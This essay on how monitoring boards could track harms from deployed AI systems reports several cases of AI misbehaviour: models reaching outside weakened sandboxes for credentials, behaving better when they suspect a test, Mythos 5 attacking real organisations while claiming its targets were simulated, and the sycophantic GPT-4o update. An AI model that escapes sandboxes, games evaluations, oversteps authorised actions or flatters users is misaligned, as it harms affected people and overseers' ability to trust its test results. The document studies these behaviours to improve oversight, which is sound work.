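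The thresholds are often vague. In a biology exercise, expert teams wrote research reports with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that matching the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have crossed it. Without an answer, Anthropic has no criterion for stopping based on this measurement.

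Outside assessment still requires judgement. METR (2026), which evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release, found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on one test and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. It also thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain.

### Misbehaviour in tests

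Testers can also measure a model's behavior by giving it an ordinary task with an opportunity to break a rule and counting how often it does so. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Pogorelec reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

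A numerical rule would work well for a model like Mythos 5, because a few dozen scenarios are enough to distinguish a rate of 39% from one of 3%. Reliably distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take more than 100,000 scenarios per model, so a board should not treat Mythos 5.2 as safer than Opus 5.5 based on these figures.

The rate also depends on what the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which recent Claude models reach outside a weakened sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehave there far less often than earlier models did. A rule that counted every exit would halt a model that would pass if the rule counted only misbehavior. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, also reduced the number of exits, so the charter would have to specify the model's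 instructions as well as the threshold.

A more serious problem is that the model may know it is being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though it was not necessarily sure. A rate measured in testing is useful only if it predicts behaviour in real use, and this one mostly shows how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

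A model's average misbehavior rate can be far below its rate in scenarios it believes are real. In an invented example, a model goes through 1,000 scenarios, suspects a test in 960 of them and misbehaves in 31, a rate of 3.1%. If all 31 cases were among the 40 scenarios in which it suspected nothing, its rate in those would be 78%. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is that bad, but the average alone could not rule it out.

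There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the task measured agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study that peralice calls very tentative, and a real test would seldom be labelled so plainly.

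Anthropic's own audit also linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement in newer models comes from better training or from recognising tests.

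In July 2026, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

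Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A monitoring board could halt a deployment because of a high rate of bad behaviour in tests, but it should not expand one on the basis of a low rate alone.

Monitoring real use avoids part of the problem. Anthropic found one kind of misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 completions (single responses) it monitored. Even at that rate, a billion completions could include up to 100,000 cases. A board would also need to know how serious they were.

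### Confirmed incidents

A confirmed incident is a harmful event that investigators have traced to the model. It is the closest AI equivalent to a death in a drug trial because the harm has already happened, but such incidents are difficult to find.

Anthropic began searching its own records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published nine days later, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The tests were misconfigured, so models that were supposedly in a simulation had access to the open internet.

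That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed others. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had occurred in January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

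If Anthropic had not looked, its count would have been zero. A company can therefore keep its incident count low by searching less, without hiding anything. The charter would also have to specify how the search is done, including which logs investigators check, how often they check them, and who decides whether a case is real. It should also require people to recheck a sample of the cases an AI reviewer clears.

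Incidents this rare can't support a rule based on rates. Suppose an old version caused four incidents and a new version, with the same amount of use, caused eight. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce a split at least that bad for the new version about one time in five. A rule that halts the rollout after a single confirmed break-in would be much more practical, because a board can decide that one break-in is too many without knowing the rate.

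### Outcomes in individual users

Chatbots can also harm people without breaking into anything, and OpenAI has published some of the best-known figures on users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of the people active in a given week showed each of three warning signs:

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million users |
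|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The Decoder calculated the number of people in each group from ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

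The figures count people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, many of whom would have been in distress anyway. Measuring how many people ChatGPT harmed requires a comparison with people who did not use it. A halt rule based on the 0.07% figure would also be unreliable because the signs are so rare. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

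A hypothetical detector catches 90% of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 700 of a million users have these signs, the detector flags 630 of them and about 10,000 users without them, so only about 6% of its flags are correct. If an update raised the rate of false flags from 1% to 1.1%, the total would rise by about 1,000, while a true doubling of psychosis and mania would add only about 630. A board monitoring the total could therefore mistake the effect of a detector update for a large rise in psychosis and mania.

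The quality of ChatGPT's answers is a better endpoint, because the developer controls it and a new version can change it quickly. But the improvement OpenAI reported varied with the measure. It estimated that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real use. On an automated test, the share fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers, although they were comparing the update with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also wrote the definitions it used both to train the model and to score it.

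Clinicians don't always agree on what a bad answer is. In OpenAI's reviews, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. If reviewers under the illustrative charter wrongly marked 2% of safe answers as dangerous, the chance of catching a rise in dangerous answers from 1% to 1.5% at the first review would drop from about 50% to about 20%. Because the grading is blind, such mistakes would rarely cause a false halt but could easily hide a real problem.

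The board must also find enough conversations. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 3,000 of the 2 million users in the charter's first stage would show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week. The board might just be able to collect the 5,000 conversations it needs from the new version in two weeks, if its software missed very few. For a rarer problem such as psychosis, it would need a larger or longer stage.

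### Social indicators

Some possible harms do not show up in any one conversation. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) says society should monitor released AI systems for effects such as those on employment, inequality and trust in information during elections. Stein and Dunlop found that research on AI's effects was poor and that predictions were inconsistent.

The unemployment rate would be a poor endpoint, even though a developer would struggle to manipulate it. Many things affect unemployment, and one chatbot update reaching 1% of users would have no visible effect on it. Many harms of this kind also develop too slowly to appear during a rollout that lasts weeks. A numerical halt rule would either never trigger or trigger because of something unrelated to the release.

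Social indicators could still help a board decide what to measure next. Stein and Dunlop suggest governments could collect information on where and how people use AI, the way Britain's statistics office collects anonymised card payment data. They also warn that government scanning of private conversations would limit political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian.

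### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI has described in detail how the new version was sycophantic despite good metrics. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

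Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, comparing the update with the existing version on a small number of users. The measures included thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, so a higher rating could mean that the model had become more helpful or only that it had become better at winning approval. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

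The one warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of its release process, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' doubts and its good results. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

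OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It spent the weekend reading feedback and watching early use, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for up to five days.

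This quick recovery supports the developers' argument that they can act faster than a board. But a board with a numerical rule based on the A/B test would also have approved the launch, since the users in the test liked the update. The illustrative charter would have helped only if sycophancy had led to more dangerous answers for people at risk of suicide, and OpenAI published no figures on that. Otherwise, the board would have had to use its clause on unforeseen harm, based on little more than the testers' unease.

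OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches when indirect measures or testers' impressions point to issues such as deception or personality problems, even if A/B tests look good.

### Too many alarms

Measuring everything that might go wrong, an obvious response to the GPT-4o episode, would raise the risk of a false alarm, just as extra looks at the data do in a trial. Suppose that a board checks 20 independent signals every week, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Over a 12-week rollout, the board makes 240 checks, so if it halted at every alarm, it would have about a 91% chance (1 − 0.99²⁴⁰) of halting a safe product.

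| Signals checked weekly | False alarm in a given week | At least one in 12 weeks | At least one in 12 weeks if a fresh test has to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 3% | 30% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 18% | 91% | 2.4% |

The board could keep all 20 signals and require stronger evidence from each, as Pocock did for each look. Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% over 12 weeks would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per check, or one in 4,700. The board would then miss many moderate problems until they grew.

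It is usually better to let only two or three endpoints trigger a halt. For a chatbot, these might be the share of dangerous answers and any confirmed case of grave harm. For a coding agent, the board could use the rate of misuse outside a test sandbox instead of the share of dangerous answers. The board could still watch the other signals, but an alarm from one of them would start an investigation without stopping the rollout.

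The last column of the table shows the value of confirmation. Someone outside the product team draws a new sample, and the board halts the deployment only if the problem appears again. The sample has to be new because signals from the same users in the same week are not independent. A widely reported suicide, for instance, could change what people talk about and set off several alarms at once, and the board might think the alarms corroborate each other.

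Requiring a second test to confirm a harm signal also makes it more likely that a real problem will be missed. If a problem has an 80% chance of showing up in each test, it has only a 64% chance of showing up in both. The rollout should stay at its current size while the second test runs, so that waiting does not expose more people. After a grave incident, the board would need to establish only that the incident happened and that the model caused it, without waiting for another.

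Written rules also need to leave room for testers' judgement, which OpenAI's release process did not do in April 2025. For example, if three testers independently report that a model seems wrong, the charter could bar the rollout from expanding until the board has questioned them and published its answer. The testers would not need to prove harm or identify the fault, and a good A/B result would not be enough to overrule them.

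## Whether harm can be measured without a control group

A trial's monitoring committee can attribute extra deaths to a drug because patients were assigned to take it at random. Random assignment spreads age, illness, income and everything else that affects health roughly evenly between the groups, including things nobody thought to measure. If more people die in the treated group, the cause is either the drug or chance, and the committee can calculate how often chance alone would produce so large a gap.

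A company that gives a new chatbot to everyone on the same day can compare its users only with themselves before the release, when other conditions also differed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) includes a case study of chatbots and self-harm in which estimated incidents rose between two periods, but use rose faster, so estimated incidents per use fell. Dividing by use corrects for growth in use, but not for a recession, a bad winter or a change in the mix of users.

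Just taking part in a study can also change people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week became less lonely, but so did the control group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring. Without that group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement.

Four designs could give a monitoring board some kind of comparison:

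| Design | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | One user's version does not affect other people, and early results predict later ones | Users influence each other, or the harm takes longer than the test |
| Long-term holdout group | The holdout avoids the new system, and the system stays the same | People use a competitor's product, and the company keeps updating its own |
| Staggered release by region | Without the release, early and late regions would have changed by the same amount | The company starts with unusual regions |
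| Natural experiment, such as a sudden ban | Nothing else changed at that moment, and people complied | Other events coincide, or people get around the ban |

### A/B tests and holdout groups

An A/B test is a randomised trial, so a board would not have to invent a way to run one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that large platforms each run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically lasting between three days and three months. The paper draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities.

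The experts thought that an effect rarely changes direction after the test ends. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. But platforms mostly measure whether people come back and spend money, and even effects on these measures sometimes reverse. Facebook once switched off some of its defences against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, which a board would have seen as a success, but after two years they were less active.

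A company can also choose a measure that counts the harm as a benefit. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that developers who pick updates by A/B test will gradually select models that keep people coming back. A chatbot that made its users dependent would do well in such a test, much as the flattering GPT-4o update did in April 2025. Afterward, OpenAI said it might let volunteers try some models before launch. Volunteers differ from other users, so the company would learn more by giving the new model to a random half of the volunteers and comparing them with the other half.

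A holdout group extends the comparison for months or years. Sigerson and colleagues found no substitute for a well-run long experiment, but holdouts are expensive to maintain and deprive some users of a better product, so platforms tend to reserve them for their most important changes. The company also keeps improving the version everyone else has, so after a year the holdout shows the combined effect of all those changes, and it is hard to tell which one caused any harm.

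People in a chatbot holdout can use a competitor's chatbot instead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this contamination among the main threats to AI trials. Connections between users cause a similar problem. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that work between two people and stay off if either is in the holdout. If a tenth of users are held out, everyone else can use the feature with only about nine tenths of their contacts.

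The software itself can carry an effect from one group to the other. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a video service that learns from treated users may change its recommendations to the control group too. A chatbot company that trained both versions on everyone's ratings would have the same problem. In these cases the two groups become more alike, so a real harm looks smaller than it is.

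### How many people a board would need

Suppose that a serious event, such as a psychiatric emergency, normally happens to 10 people in 100,000 during the study, and that a new chatbot raises this to 12. The board wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a two-sided test at the 5% level. For rare events, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00010 + 0.00012) ÷ (0.00012 − 0.00010)² ≈ 4.3 million

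The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 4.3 million people in each group, the board would expect about 430 cases on the old version and 520 on the new one. The gap in the rates appears squared at the bottom of the formula, so small effects quickly become very expensive to detect:

| Rate on the new version, if the old version's is 10 per 100,000 | People needed in each group |
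|---|---|
| 20 | 235,000 |
| 15 | 785,000 |
| 12 | 4.3 million |
| 11 | 16.5 million |

Contamination has the same effect. If so many people in the control group used a similar chatbot that the group's rate rose to 11, while the treated group's rate stayed at 12, the board would need about 18 million people in each group.

The length of follow-up matters as much as the number of people followed. If 10 per 100,000 is the rate for a whole year, the board has to follow 4.3 million people per group for a year. It would need about 56 million per group to get the same number of cases in the four-week second stage of the illustrative charter, which provides 20 million. The charter can use a much smaller sample because its endpoint, dangerous answers to at-risk users, is far more common than the injuries those answers might cause.

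A large service could still run the year-long study. If the chatbot with 200 million users gave the new version to almost everyone, a holdout of about 2 million users (1%) would be enough, because the board would know the rate in the treated group almost exactly. Counting the events would be harder, because a developer can see conversations but not hospital admissions. It would need access to health records or a survey that millions of people answered.

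### Two trials of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

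By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because every group used a chatbot and no group went without one. Participants who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but this is only a correlation because they chose how long to talk. The analysis adjusted for how lonely they were at the start, but someone whose month went badly may have turned to the chatbot more.

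The trial is better at comparing versions of the chatbot. With time spent held constant, people who used either voice version were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, though the advantage faded with heavy use. A monitoring board would usually want to compare a new version with the current one in this way, but the comparison would miss any harm that both versions cause equally.

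After a release, researchers can create a control group by paying people to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned 2,895 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and found the effects stated in its title. All participants had agreed to stop for $40 a week, so the study left out people too attached to ChatGPT to accept. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI assistants, which may have influenced their answers about loneliness.

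Following users for longer does not replace random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, but only 439 of them answered a second survey about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but they could not observe how the other 743 were doing, or how any of the users would have done without the chatbot.

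The trial in Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot and let people get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, when the conversation allowed. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

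Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, the shifts were about 1 percentage point for covert persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, because its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

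After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the covert message, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot to create more openings for it. Even then, 40% never encountered it. More exposure did not seem to increase persuasion either, since people whose earlier chats offered the most openings were no more persuaded than those with the fewest, despite having more than twice as many persuasive conversations.

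A laboratory test of the open conversation alone would have made the chatbot look about ten times as influential as the covert version was in practice. A before-and-after survey could not have separated a shift of 0.034 from everything else that affects opinion over eight weeks. The trial does not rule out a larger effect from a more determined company, because Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, told it to be restrained and tested one issue. They also cancelled a follow-up survey because the first effect was so small, so they could not measure how long the effect lasted.

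### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this staggered release to estimate Facebook's effect on students. The researchers combined arrival dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a national student health survey from 2000 to 2008. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change at colleges still without it.

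Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, estimated to be equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. The survey did not ask who had an account, so the estimate covers whole student bodies, including anyone who felt worse because their friends were online. An experiment that paid a few scattered students to leave Facebook would have missed most of that indirect harm.

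The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, mental health at the early and late colleges would have changed by the same amount. But Facebook started with elite universities and reached less selective colleges later. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group of colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. If the analysis leaves out either the first group or the last, the result is no longer statistically significant. The estimate therefore depends heavily on comparing places like Harvard with community colleges.

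Braghieri and colleagues replied that students in the first group may have been more vulnerable and had used Facebook for longer, so leaving them out could understate the harm. They had also compared students at the same college with different lengths of exposure, which avoids the assumption about trends between colleges, and found that the effect grew with exposure. Their study is good evidence that Facebook did some harm, but how much is less certain.

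An AI developer could avoid much of this argument by choosing at random which regions get a product first. Some companies already stagger releases for their own reasons. Change.org gave most countries its AI writing tool in October 2023 but delayed it in Australia, New Zealand and India. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used that delay to analyse 279,131 petitions, and found that the tool changed how people wrote them but did not make them more successful.

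The comparison is possible only while some regions still lack the system. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found AI answers in search results in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. The few countries left out included France, Turkey, Iran, China and Cuba, which would be a poor control group for the rest of the world.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

When OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after an order from the country's data protection authority, it created a natural experiment. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing Italians with Austrians, French and Spaniards over the four working days before the block and the four after it.

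The block had no clear effect on overall output. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. More experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as closing bug reports. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took time to fix, or it may just have been distracting them.

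Italians could still use AI, however. Searches for tools that hide a user's location jumped after the block, and programmers still had GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard. The study therefore measures the effect of making one chatbot harder to reach for a few days.

An earlier version of the same research, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had a very different main result. It reported that programmers affiliated with an organisation became about 50% less likely to publish a software release in the first two working days. Neither version found a clear effect on total activity. The main result depended on which programmers and which kind of output the researchers singled out.

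*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that shares of Italian firms with more exposure to the technology did about 9% worse during the block than shares of firms with less. Share prices reflect what investors expected the block to cost. Neither the price data nor the GitHub data could show whether ChatGPT had harmed anyone's privacy, the concern behind the order.

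### Harm to people who never use the product

The calculations above assume that the new version harms the people who have it. Suppose that a random half of a country's 50 million people get a chatbot that is better at writing fraudulent messages. Criminals in that half use it to cheat an extra 10,000 people, without knowing which version their victims have. About 5,000 victims are in each group. People in both groups are cheated at the same rate, so the trial would show no harm, and neither would a larger one.

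Competition for work can be even more misleading. If half of a country's translators get a new AI tool and take clients from the other half, average income might rise from 100 to 110 among those with the tool and fall from 100 to 80 among those without it. A trial comparing the two groups would show a benefit of 30, although the average translator is worse off by 5. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) calls this a competitive spillover and distinguishes it from a social spillover, in which people affect their friends or contacts.

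False or low-quality material online also reaches both groups, because they read the same websites. A website can also lose visitors without using the AI product. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) studies whether Google's AI summaries reduce traffic to Wikipedia. Google made the summaries available across the United States in May 2024 but only began introducing them in the European Union in early 2025. The paper therefore compares traffic to English articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French. The comparison is imprecise because many people outside the United States read English Wikipedia, but it is at least an attempt to measure harm to non-users.

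### Randomising whole regions

The guidelines for AI trials recommend randomising units large enough to contain the spillover. For translators who compete locally, that might mean giving the tool to everyone in some cities and no one in others. The board could then compare average income across whole cities, which would include both the gains and the losses. It could do the same with local unemployment, or with bullying in schools.

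Comparing regions requires a much larger trial, because regions differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose, in the earlier example of a rise from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000, that regions' normal rates typically vary by about 25% around the average. With a million people in each region, the standard formula for such trials gives about 35 regions per group, or 35 million people per group instead of 4.3 million. Even with ten million people in each region, the board would still need more than 30 regions per group. Pairing similar regions, or comparing each with its own past, would reduce the number needed.

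Regional trials also cannot contain a harm that crosses borders. A criminal in a region with the new chatbot can defraud someone in a region without it, and a false article reaches both. Simulations in *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) show that when a treatment leaks into neighbouring areas, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero. For online fraud, the smallest region that contained most of the harm might be a whole language area, and there are too few of those to randomise. A board would have to rely on investigating individual cases and on restrictions placed on the model before release.

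Users would need to know that the company was comparing versions, how long the comparison would last, what information the company would collect and whether it would link that information to outside records. They should also know how to leave the study, but they would not need to know which version they had. Velez and colleagues told participants how long the study would last and that they might encounter persuasive information. They acknowledge that knowing this may have affected the result.

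A regional trial would also need a public notice naming the regions, the possible harms and who could stop it. Residents who had never used the chatbot could complain, but they could not opt out of the effects of their neighbours using it.

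## How to monitor a system that keeps changing

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, so every result is evidence about one treatment, but an AI system may change several times between two meetings of a monitoring board. The illustrative charter requires the rollout to restart at 1% if the company changes the model after a halt, but it has no rule for ordinary updates between reviews.

| What changes | Example | Why earlier results may no longer apply |
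|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer retrains the model | Any behaviour can change, including behaviour nobody meant to alter |
| Instructions | The developer rewrites the standing text that the model receives before each conversation | The model may refuse more or fewer requests within minutes |
| Tools | A chatbot gains access to users' email | An old mistake can have new consequences |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter that blocked too many harmless requests | More dangerous requests reach the same model |
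| Users | A trick for getting round the safeguards spreads online | The same system receives different requests |

A company that builds its product on another developer's model may not know when that model changes. The last row of the table applies even if no company changes its software. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis. More patients have flu in flu season, and a mutation can change their symptoms, so a program that was accurate in spring may be less accurate in winter.

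Updating a system during monitoring makes it unclear which version the past evidence applies to. Suppose reviewers audit 10,000 conversations and find 16 incidents, a rate of 1.6 per 1,000. If 8 of them came from 8,000 conversations with the old version and 8 from 2,000 conversations after an update, the rate rose from 1 per 1,000 to 4 per 1,000, and the combined rate of 1.6 is wrong for both versions.

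Strictly, evidence applies only to the exact combination of model, instructions, tools, safeguards and users that produced it. A board that applied this rule literally would never collect enough evidence to decide anything. The board therefore has to decide in advance which changes are small enough for the old evidence to count. Medical regulators have worked on a similar problem.

### Change control plans for medical AI

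A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. For AI devices, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA reviews the planned changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can later make them without another application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; latest version August 2025) explains what a plan should contain.

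Each plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes, the performance the manufacturer expects, how often it will update the device and whether updates will be automatic. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance and release the update. The impact assessment covers the risks and benefits of each change, how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

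Changes that may qualify include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting data from new equipment of the same kind, and adapting the device to a group of patients within the approved population. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA's invented examples show where the line falls:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms, if the device still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original | Claiming that the retrained model can predict an emergency before it starts |
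| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more smartphones, if their cameras meet a set standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, if the manufacturer judges the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

In the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes a permitted change but departs from the agreed method. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses in its summary of the current version that manufacturers must carry out changes exactly as the plan prescribes. If an update misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it should record the failure and drop the update.

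A monitoring board could borrow the FDA's recommendation that manufacturers test each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing only with the most recent version would let performance decline a little at a time. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update.

These plans suit a device with one narrow purpose better than a general chatbot. The FDA recommends that they contain a limited number of specific, testable changes, and "make the model more helpful" is neither specific nor easy to test. The plans also have no track record with medical chatbots, because no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, as MedTech Dive reported in September 2026.

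In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates to another company's model, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Comments closed on 19 October. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year.

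### A test that stays valid at every look

The charter fixes its review dates because checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If a system can change on any day, the board needs a test it can check on any day. The statistician Abraham Wald published one such test in 1945. It uses a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the feared rate is true, divided by their probability if the expected rate is true.

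Suppose that the board expects 1 incident per 1,000 audited conversations and fears 2. The ratio starts at 1. Each incident doubles it, and each conversation without an incident multiplies it by 0.998 ÷ 0.999, which lowers it by about 0.1%. It takes about 690 clean conversations to cancel out one incident. After 10,000 conversations with 20 incidents, the ratio is:

2²⁰ × (0.998 ÷ 0.999)⁹⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 48

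With 10 incidents, the ratio would be about 0.05. If the board halts the rollout when the ratio reaches 20, only the first result leads to a halt.

| Conversations audited | Incidents expected at 1 per 1,000 | Incidents expected at 2 per 1,000 | Incidents needed for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 40 | 34 |

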